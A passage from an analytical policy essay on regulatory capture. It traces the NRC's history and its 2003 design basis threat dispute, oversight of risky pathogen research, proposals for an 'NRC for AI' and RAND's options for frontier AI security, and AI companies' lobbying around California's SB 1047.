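The 1974 Act dealt with one cause of capture, the conflict between two legal duties. It did little about the regulator's dependence on companies for information, and later laws added a financial dependence by making the NRC recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. This gives companies less influence than it might seem, since they cannot withhold a compulsory fee to punish a strict inspector, and Congress still sets the budget. But the fees do give companies a reason to complain to Congress about the length of every review.

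The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows that even a regulator with no duty to promote its industry can favour a company. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in parts of the reactor and prepared an order to shut it down by the end of the year for inspection. The owner asked for more time, and the staff let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

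The inspector general's finding resembles Vance's explanation in 1956, except that the interest at stake was one company's income rather than a national programme. The false information is a separate problem, because even a regulator with no wish to help the company might have allowed the delay if it believed the company. A dispute in 2003 over what kind of attacker plants must be able to repel raised similar suspicions about the NRC's security rules.

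### The charge that the NRC was too cautious

Many critics make the opposite complaint, that the NRC has stifled nuclear power. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years under the licensing process that the NRC overhauled in March 2026. The critics reason that officials will face blame if they approve a reactor that later fails, but hardly anyone blames them when a safe reactor is never built. Extra questions also cost the NRC little, because the applicant pays for the time.

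The figure of two reactors is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts only Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which used a procedure dating from 1989. It leaves out two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee that started up during those decades under the older two-step procedure. A count of finished reactors also doesn't show how many projects failed because of the NRC and how many because of cheap gas, slow growth in demand or poor construction management.

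The evidence on whether regulation raised costs is also mixed. In the 1950s, when the regulator was eager to help them, utilities already expected nuclear plants to cost much more than coal plants. In a 2020 paper in Joule, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But rules can also increase the amount of supervision a project needs, so the NRC may have contributed to the soft costs.

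A regulator can be too lenient with existing plants and too demanding of new ones. Companies with old plants have already paid to meet its rules, and it may treat them sympathetically when something goes wrong, while a newcomer with an unfamiliar design faces years of questions. Critics who want stricter inspections of existing plants and those who want faster licences for new ones may therefore both be right.

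### Executive Order 14300 and the President's power

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause.

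A year later the Supreme Court largely settled the question. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, it held that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the President's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, 2026). The court signalled an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank (The Spokesman-Review, *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner*, 2026).

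*Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets the ruling as extending to NRC commissioners. It also cites an early 2025 order that requires independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review. A president can now dismiss a commissioner who refuses.

The NRC has been rewriting its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that NRC officials said in March 2026 that they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline. Some of the work fell behind, including a sweeping revision of reactor licensing and oversight that was still only a proposal in September, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Several of the completed rules affect protections that Congress created because of the AEC.

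The reforms of 1957 included public hearings. A final rule of 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for contested licence hearings. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the NRC expects to complete most of these hearings within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. The rule does not change the test for who may bring a challenge. After public comments, the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue the substance of their case before it had admitted their objections.

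The separation from the Department of Energy dates from 1974. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies support a licence application with analysis and test data from demonstration reactors run under that department or the Department of Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and reactor companies, called the usual route slow and expensive. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, and it added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same. Reusing sound test data is sensible, but a regulator short of staff may accept another agency's conclusions along with its measurements.

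The NRC is short of staff. It has lost employees at an unusual rate, and the White House budget plan for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them.

The ACRS, the panel that the AEC overrode in 1956, is also losing part of its role. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of 17 November that limits the panel to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The panel would no longer automatically review licence renewals or assess the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The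 panel's chairman, Greg Halnon, spoke in favour of the rule. The NRC estimates that it would save less than $400,000 a year, so the main argument for the change must be faster decisions.

On the day of the deadline, the NRC also issued guidance for companies whose designs the Department of Energy or the military had already authorised, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

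The NRC is fairly clearly not independent of the President. He told it what to change and by when, removed a commissioner, and now has a court ruling that would probably let him remove the others. In a press release on the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) said that Trump had directed it to "cut red tape and enable nuclear energy deployment". That is close to the promotional duty that Congress gave the AEC in 1954. If a president wants reactors quickly and can dismiss the people who license them, the old conflict of duties can return without any change to the 1974 Act. This is an inference, and nobody can yet show that the new rules have made a plant less safe. Congress had also pushed for faster licensing, passing the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties in 2024.

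### Who oversees risky pathogen research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has two duties much like the AEC's. It pays for research on dangerous pathogens and helps decide whether that research is safe enough to go ahead. Its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, also carries out such research. Since 2017, the department has had its own committee to review proposed research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous before funding it.

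In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, a Texas A&M University paper, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) question how well this works. Officials sent the committee only four projects between 2017 and 2024. Yet in a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 53 of 368 respondents at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might create such pathogens. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents worked at the same institution and that others may have misunderstood the definition. Even so, four projects seems low. It is unclear from these figures why more projects did not reach the committee. A vague definition could explain it as well as a funder's reluctance to hold up its own grants.

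Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, asked a Senate subcommittee in August 2022 to give oversight to an independent agency. Snyder and colleagues have worked out the idea in the most detail and name the NRC as one of their models, along with the regulators of aviation, finance and chemical safety. The agency they propose would be separate from every body that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. It would make rules for all high-risk work, whoever paid for it, and its own panel would review the experiments most likely to produce a pandemic pathogen. It could fund studies of laboratory safety but not the dangerous research itself. A separate board would collect reports of accidents and near misses without punishing the people who reported them, except in cases such as recklessness or fraud.

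The case for covering private laboratories does not depend on any conflict of interest. Snyder and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6 per cent of American research on human pathogens gets no federal oversight. They also describe a warehouse in Reedley, California, where a local inspector in 2022 found an illegal facility with nearly a thousand mice and samples of about twenty infectious agents. Fourteen agencies became involved, and officials were unsure who was responsible for what. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that the site held no select agents and that the agency therefore had no authority to help test the samples or clean up. The nuclear comparison works well here, because a nuclear operator needs an NRC licence whether its money is public or private.

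The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025 with a companion bill in the House, is narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), it would create a board within the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk research. This would separate review from funding, as the 1974 Act separated regulation from promotion, but the board would not license laboratories as the NRC licenses reactors. A privately funded laboratory could still do such research without the board's approval.

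Defenders of the present system can point to its record. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the health department's procedures generally assess an experiment's risks and the precautions against them, and that its agencies can refuse to fund or conduct work that remains too dangerous. Federal departments have carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations on laboratory safety and security that GAO made over the past decade. But GAO criticised the health department for telling the public too little about its reviews. A 2023 recommendation to use standard terms for the most dangerous research, which might have reduced the confusion over definitions, had still not been carried out in December 2025.

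A regulator also needs people who understand the science, and many of them work for the bodies that fund it. In 1956, Anderson's staff gave the same reason for not splitting the AEC. Snyder and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this objection by reporting that the biosafety workforce is ageing and has few formal training programmes. The NRC found staff after 1975, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory work, whereas a biology agency would have to assemble its staff from several departments.

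Some researchers also told Snyder and colleagues that new oversight would slow science down. Snyder and colleagues reply that the existing patchwork of rules already takes a lot of money and time. One high-security laboratory spends more than $1 million and a thousand working hours a year on compliance, and different agencies sometimes repeat the same inspection. They add that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified rules and productive researchers. Strong oversight and good science can therefore coexist, but an American agency might still cause the kind of delays that critics blame on the NRC.

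The government has paused some of the disputed work without settling who should oversee it. Executive Order 14292, signed by Trump on 5 May 2025, gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding. In June 2025, NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects pending a new policy. In January 2026, months after the deadline, GAO still described that policy as forthcoming. It listed the two bills for an independent board as proposals, along with another bill that would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work.

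Snyder and colleagues wanted their authority to report directly to the President, partly to avoid "undue political influence". After the ruling in *Slaughter*, such a board could still be independent of NIH, but a president who wanted a particular experiment approved, or a whole field shut down, could probably dismiss members who disagreed.

### An "NRC for AI"

Sam Altman made a similar proposal for AI in May 2023, when he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw those licences. Such an agency would resemble the NRC in its early years more than the NRC of today. In the 1950s the AEC judged each reactor individually because nobody knew enough to write general standards, and the chairman of its safety panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was a matter of judgment. AI testers are in much the same position.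 When few fixed standards constrain the people assessing safety, it matters more whether they also have a duty that favours approval.

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies draw a different lesson in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They admire the 1954 Act because it allowed private companies to develop nuclear technology under one federal regulator, and they want similarly clear, central rules for AI to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. Such rules might override some states' AI laws. Central rules may well help companies, but twenty years after the Act, Congress broke up the regulator that de La Bruyère and Picarsic praise. Its founders also wanted to win a race against a foreign power, which was one reason commissioners put off settling safety questions.

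The strongest objection to an "NRC for AI" is the NRC's reputation for delay. The most complex reactor applications usually have an 18-month review schedule. A reactor may run for decades, so its owner can recover the cost of a long review, but a developer may replace an AI model within a year. A review that long would leave the public using older models, which may be less safe, while foreign developers carried on. It could also protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and safety staff, from smaller competitors. An AI regulator could limit these harms by licensing only the few most capable models and setting deadlines for its decisions. Like the NRC now, it would then have to work out how to meet a deadline when the evidence is incomplete.

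The United States has no licensing agency for AI. Its main body for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, whose legal mission includes promoting American commerce. When renaming the centre, the department also made it the industry's main government contact for testing AI systems.

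This arrangement partly resembles the AEC, though the centre has much less power. It cannot refuse a licence or shut down a company, and developers submit their models for testing voluntarily. A conflict of duties could still affect which dangers it tests for, how plainly it reports a bad result, and whether it publishes that result before a model's release. The AEC's cooling tests are the closest precedent, because the researchers did their job properly but their superiors tried to keep the results quiet. If Congress makes the centre's tests a condition of releasing a model, the case for moving it out of the Department of Commerce will be much stronger.

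## The 2003 dispute over the attacker that nuclear plants must repel

In April 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided what kind of terrorist attack American nuclear power plants had to be able to stop. The plants' owners would pay for the defences, and they had already told the NRC which ones they considered too expensive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later compared the NRC's drafts with its final decision and found that several changes matched the industry's objections. The public version of GAO's report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), omits the number of attackers, the names of their weapons and the size of their bomb, which remain secret.

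### How the design basis threat drives cost

The decision revised the plants' design basis threat, the official description of the attacker they must repel. At a power plant, the main fear is that the attacker will damage the reactor or the spent fuel and release radiation. The description covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb, and any help from an employee. The NRC issued the first one in the late 1970s. It added the vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. The description has never been meant to cover the worst attack imaginable.

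Before an owner can run a plant, the NRC must approve a plan for defending it against this attacker, so almost every line of the attacker's description requires the owner to buy something. A larger bomb does damage from further away, so the barriers must be further out and the site needs more land. After 2003, the plants that GAO visited built a second ring of barriers outside the first, mostly from concrete blocks and at one site from boulders weighing up to seven tons. A larger group of attackers meant more guards on each shift, more cameras and more bullet-resistant posts. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, put the cost of all security improvements since September 11, 2001 at over $1.2 billion. That is about $18 million for each of the 65 sites, although some of the money was spent on complying with other new rules, such as limits on guards' working hours.

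The NRC tests the defences with mock attacks, known as force-on-force inspections. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation, with lasers in place of bullets. An inspection usually includes three exercises over three days. In late 2004 the NRC began a programme to test each site every three years instead of every eight. It had tested 27 of the 65 sites by the end of March 2006, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), testimony to a House subcommittee.

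Mock attacks can expose serious weaknesses. At one site, GAO watched attackers enter the protected area in all three exercises and reach their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the NRC judged the defence adequate at a second inspection.

But the mock attackers are normally limited to the numbers, weapons and explosives in the design basis threat. Anything the NRC removes from that description is also left out of the test, so a plant can pass without showing that it could stop a stronger attacker.

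The exercises had other faults. Owners knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and at one site some of the referees were plant employees with no background in security. Holt and Andrews (2008), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, also describe a conflict of interest. The industry had chosen Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate such conflicts.

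### The draft, the objections and the vote

The NRC's Threat Assessment Section drafts the design basis threat from intelligence that other agencies supply. In 1999 its staff began developing a screening procedure to make their recommendations more consistent. They set aside capabilities that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group would. For each remaining weapon or tactic, they ask which groups have used it, how often, how well guarded the targets were, and whether the country was at peace.

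Very little intelligence concerns nuclear plants specifically, so defining the attacker depends heavily on judgment. The staff based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells worldwide. They reasoned that a larger group would be easier to detect before it struck, and that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily attack the same plant.

In January 2003 NRC staff sent a draft to plant owners, NEI, other federal agencies and state governments. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop, and at what cost. NEI objected to three parts of the draft.

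NEI considered the vehicle bomb too large and proposed a smaller one. It wrote that a bomb of that size was improbable, that the authorities would be likely to detect it, and that some sites did not have enough land to keep it at a safe distance.

It also opposed requiring plants to defend against several weapons. Defending against one would cost $1 million to $7 million per site initially and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Another would make the plants' existing ballistic shielding obsolete.

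The last objection was to the "active violent insider", an employee who uses force to help the attackers. NEI estimated that defending against such a person would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for extra staff. It said the industry had found no cost-effective solution and had already tightened the rules on who could enter a plant unescorted.

The threat staff continued to analyse intelligence as they received these comments. By the April version, which went to the commissioners, they had reduced the vehicle bomb to the size NEI proposed. They explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including it would not be reasonable or practical. They had also removed some of the weapons NEI opposed, saying attackers had seldom used them in armed assaults. But they kept the violent insider. They also kept one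 weapon on NEI's list, because their analysis showed that terrorists had used it extensively around the world since the 1970s.

The commissioners then voted to accept the staff's number of attackers and the reduced bomb, although one commissioner preferred the larger bomb and suggested exempting sites that were short of land. They also lowered the weight of equipment that each attacker was assumed to carry and removed two more weapons, including the one the staff had kept over NEI's objection.

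The staff had concluded that terrorists could plausibly use either weapon against an American plant, and GAO considered the intelligence behind that conclusion strong. The memorandum recording the decision to drop the weapons gave no reason for it. In the written votes, one commissioner said the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to meet it. A commissioner who had voted to keep both weapons later said he thought defending against one of them was affordable.

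The violent insider stayed in the description of the attacker, but the commissioners added that a human reliability programme could make such an insider less likely. Owners could therefore address the most expensive item on NEI's list at least partly by vetting their employees. The commissioners based the provision partly on the NRC's long-standing assumption that these programmes work.

### Influence, analysis or surrender

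GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined" and did not accuse the agency of giving in to the industry, but said the way it had consulted the industry created an appearance of influence. The staff had made changes that the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. GAO also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. Each commissioner had stressed different factors, such as cost or practicality, so an outsider could not check whether they had applied any standard consistently.

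The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. It normally finished its analysis before asking for comments, but in 2003 it had deliberately done both at once to get better defences in place sooner after September 11.

Some of the evidence supports the NRC. Officials at the NRC and the Department of Energy, which has its own design basis threat for its nuclear sites, said most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than even the reduced size. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted the NRC's conclusions, though they stressed how uncertain the threat was. The staff had also refused to drop the insider, and the final description was more demanding than the one it replaced.

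The weak point in the NRC's explanation is the word "reasonable". The size of the bomb terrorists might use does not depend on how much land a utility owns. When the threat staff called the larger bomb impractical to include, they were judging what owners could be asked to do as well as describing the attacker.

Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went much further before the same House subcommittee. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, she called the NRC a "captured regulator" and said the design basis threat reflected what the industry was willing to pay for. Her best evidence is a comparison with the Department of Energy. The department relied on the same intelligence and also used private guards, but it required its sites to withstand three times as many attackers and the weapons the NRC had rejected. She said the difference arose because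 no industry was lobbying the department.

Part of that gap exists because the department sets its strictest standard for sites that hold nuclear weapons or the material for them, where a theft or detonation would be far worse than sabotage at a power plant. But GAO found that the NRC was generally less demanding even than the department's standard for comparable sites, where the danger was also sabotage. The remaining gap does not prove that lobbying weakened the NRC's standard. The department pays for its own security with public money, while the NRC imposes costs on private owners, which a regulator might hesitate to do even if nobody lobbied it.

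Brian also blamed the commissioners for the smaller bomb, but the GAO found that the staff had already reduced its size. Commissioners are entitled to weigh cost against danger, but the threat staff were supposed to tell them what attackers could do. A concession by the staff is therefore more troubling than one the commissioners make openly in a vote.

The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed. NEI seems likely to have influenced the size of the bomb, which exactly matches its proposal, although the staff might have reached the same figure on their own. Harm to the public is much harder to establish because the details are secret, and the absence of an attack since then does not show that the cuts were safe.

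### Where the company's duty ends

The argument about particular weapons reflected a disagreement over how much of a plant's defence is the owner's job. A 1967 rule exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. According to NRC officials, the rule was meant to exempt owners from defending against a possible Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida.

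The NRC did not use the rule to exempt plants from defending against al-Qaeda. But NEI argued that the larger bomb and some of the weapons were signs of an enemy covered by the rule, and the commissioners considered the same question when they voted. This stretched a rule about who the attacker is into one about how well armed the attacker is, and no one said how well armed an attacker had to be for the rule to apply. The commissioners asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on the relevant factors. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but it was not a decision paper for the commissioners to approve, and GAO found no agreed definition.

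Some limit on the owner's duty is sensible, since a utility cannot reasonably be expected to shoot down an airliner. Guards have to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. The commissioners clarified that plants do not strictly have to "defeat" an attack, because that might require offensive tactics that the law allows soldiers but not private guards to use. They gave the federal government, working with state and local police, the main responsibility for dangers beyond the guards' reach, such as an attack from the air.

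A limit on the owner's duty protects the public only if the government takes over where that duty ends. Brian doubted that it would. She pointed out that guards cannot check attackers' nationality, and that an attack would probably be over long before a police tactical team arrived. She wanted the NRC to reverse its approach, with security professionals first establishing the threat and then deciding what was needed to meet it. If private guards could not meet it, the government would step in and the industry would pay.

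Her proposal would still require judgment, because intelligence rarely yields a single figure for the largest plausible attack, and somebody must decide how much to spend on preventing an unlikely one. But it would make that decision easier to see. If the NRC described the attacker fully and then excused owners from part of the defence, the government would know exactly which part it had to provide. The gap may go unnoticed if the NRC removes a weapon from the description instead.

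### GAO's remedies and the NRC's response

GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, so that the threat staff could work without pressure or the appearance of it. It also recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what was unreasonable to ask of a private security force, including how they would weigh each factor.

The NRC neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations. It said it had returned to its usual practice of analysing the threat first and consulting afterwards. GAO thought this was not enough, because threat analysis never stops and the same staff would still be dealing with the industry. The NRC also argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that their written votes already explained their decisions. But the votes gave several different reasons, and the public could not read the details.

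Congress had already intervened with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a formal rule, with public comment on a less detailed version. The NRC had to consider 12 factors, including modern weapons and large explosive devices. The Act also made mock attacks every three years a legal requirement.

The NRC approved the rule in January 2007. Holt and Andrews report that it applied the 2003 requirements to plants generally and described attackers who might come in several teams, from several directions, or combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. It left out attacks by aircraft, which angered critics who remembered the September 11 attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned for barriers of steel beams and cables around the plants. The NRC refused, answering that the military and other federal agencies were responsible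 for stopping an aircraft, while plants already had to limit the damage from a crash. Whatever its merits, this division of labour gave both the government and the plant owner a definite task. Later in 2007, the NRC proposed that designers of new reactors take the impact of a large airliner into account.

A stricter design basis threat is of little use if the guards are not paying attention. In 2007 a television station broadcast video of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and an NRC inspection confirmed repeated instances of inattention. The plant's owner, Exelon, ended its contracts with the security company Wackenhut. The NRC concluded that security had not been significantly degraded, but John Dingell, the chairman of the House energy committee, accused the agency of failing to act on credible allegations and of being unwilling to protect the whistleblower.

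President Trump's overhaul of NRC regulations includes the security rules, so plant owners have a good opportunity to argue again that some defences cost too much. They may be right about particular requirements. But the weaknesses of 2003 could still return if the officials who assess the threat also discuss the cost of defending against it, especially now that commissioners are easier to dismiss.

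### Who would choose the attacker for AI

AI companies also have to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for, and at present the decision is largely theirs. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how other American industries have handled the problem, comparing security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, defence contractors and cloud services. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity in early 2025, although few of them worked at AI companies at the time. The researchers had too little public data on security performance to show which system protects best, so their findings are mostly about what gets companies to comply.

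They identify four things that a system of security rules needs:

- **A capable body in charge,** with legal authority, money and expertise. For years the electricity industry relied on voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow, until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005.
- **Clear requirements.** These may prescribe particular measures or set a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking.
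- **Independent verification.** The Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found some of them without basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which asks for more than a password.
- **Enforcement,** through fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity.

Mitch and colleagues then outline four ways to apply this to AI. The ratings in the table are their judgments and not measurements.

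| Option | Who would set the requirements | Who would have to follow them | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A regulator in the Department of Commerce | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An office in the General Services Administration | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium |
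| Industry certification | A committee of an industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody | Low | Low |

Under the mandatory option, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator with a five-member board. The strictest of three tiers might cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to protect these models against sophisticated hackers working for foreign governments, with measures based on the security levels for model weights that other RAND researchers had defined. Fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million and grow each day until the company fixed the problem.

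Mitch and colleagues do not use the 2003 dispute in setting out these options, so its implications for them are inferred here. Their strictest tier would require leading AI developers to withstand foreign governments, which the 1967 rule does not require of nuclear plants. The stricter requirement makes sense because foreign governments are among the most capable potential thieves of model weights, and a rule that excused companies from defending against them would leave out much of the danger. But a company is unlikely to match a foreign intelligence service on its own. It may need some of the help that Mitch and colleagues list under their voluntary option, such as shared intelligence, government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and access to government vetting of staff. A law that demanded protection against foreign governments would also need to specify which of these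 the government must provide. Otherwise the company and the government could each leave part of the defence to the other, as critics feared at nuclear plants.

The choice of option also determines who describes the attacker. In the industry consortium, developers and security experts would write the standards, and government representatives would have no vote. NEI could only object to the NRC's draft, whereas AI companies in a consortium would help write the standards. Mitch and colleagues expect a consortium to set weaker standards because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. They add that the industry's technical knowledge might help it find cheaper and more effective measures. That knowledge is a good reason to consult companies about how to stop an attacker, but a poor one for letting them decide how capable an attacker the standards should assume.

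GAO's main remedy would be harder to apply to AI. The NRC gets its intelligence from other agencies, so its threat staff could do most of their work without talking to plant owners. AI companies are often the first to see attacks on their own networks. The mandatory option would make them report serious incidents within 72 hours, and threat analysts would need to discuss those reports with them. A regulator could still keep cost out of these conversations by having another office hear the companies' objections and pass them directly to the board. The board could then accept a lower standard because of cost, provided it recorded that reason. The Department of Commerce's duty to promote business would make this separation more important.

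Under the option for federal use, a developer would choose its own assessor from an approved list, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. Approved testers can also be bad at the job. In payment-card security, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, and companies received certificates anyway. The mandatory option is better here because government specialists could carry out the penetration tests.

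An official description of the attacker that AI companies must withstand would probably be secret too, at least in its details. GAO could trace the changes to the nuclear version because its investigators had access to the January draft, the staff's April recommendations, NEI's written comments and the individual votes. An AI regulator would need to keep similar records and open them to an auditor with security clearance. Otherwise, nobody outside the regulator could tell whether it had lowered the standard because of new intelligence or because of a complaint about cost.

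## AI companies and the laws that regulate them

Since 2023 the companies that build frontier AI have publicly asked for regulation, and they have also paid lobbyists to change or stop particular bills. The United States still has no AI regulator for them to capture, but they may be able to shape the law that determines whether there will be one and what powers it will have. Utilities had less need to shape the law in 1954, because the government wanted nuclear plants more than they did.

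### What experts feared in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they promised interviewees anonymity. They showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

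Under one definition, industry influence counts as regulatory capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public, so failed lobbying does not count, however intense.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Companies influence which problems politicians worry about and which solutions seem normal. For instance, they warn that rules would make the country lose its lead over China, or publish their own safety policies before legislators draft any. Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

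Industry's influence on universities came up in ten interviews. Researchers often need companies' money and computing power to study large models, which affects what they choose to study. One interviewee described asking a group at an ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A large percentage said they had. Information management, in which companies withhold awkward facts about their models and publicise flattering ones, came up in nine interviews.

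An executive at an American advocacy group compared AI with the nuclear energy industry of the 1950s. The executive said that in both cases, most credible experts had ties to industry or wanted to work there after a spell in government. People would therefore move between government and industry more often once there were rules to interpret, the executive said.

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules to keep newcomers out. Most of the interviewees feared instead that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

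Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024, when no state had yet passed a frontier AI law. The counts show only how many interviews mentioned each channel, with the researchers' table as a prompt, and are weak evidence of how well it works.

Wei and colleagues propose more technical experts in government and civil society, and independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. They also suggest disclosing lobbyists' meetings, better enforcing limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving government, and giving outside groups access before bills are drafted. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough. Technical expertise can also bring industry influence, because companies help to fund some of the technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer said that this expertise sometimes makes offices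 less likely to favour the most extreme kinds of regulation.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much broader view of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or evade existing law. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They call the situation an emergency but say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Some of what they count, such as breaking privacy law, can happen without any influence over a regulator.

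### From SB 1047 to independent audits

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on frontier AI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including the removal of a planned state agency and tighter limits on penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

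Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power and revenue, so that objection cannot fully explain the veto.

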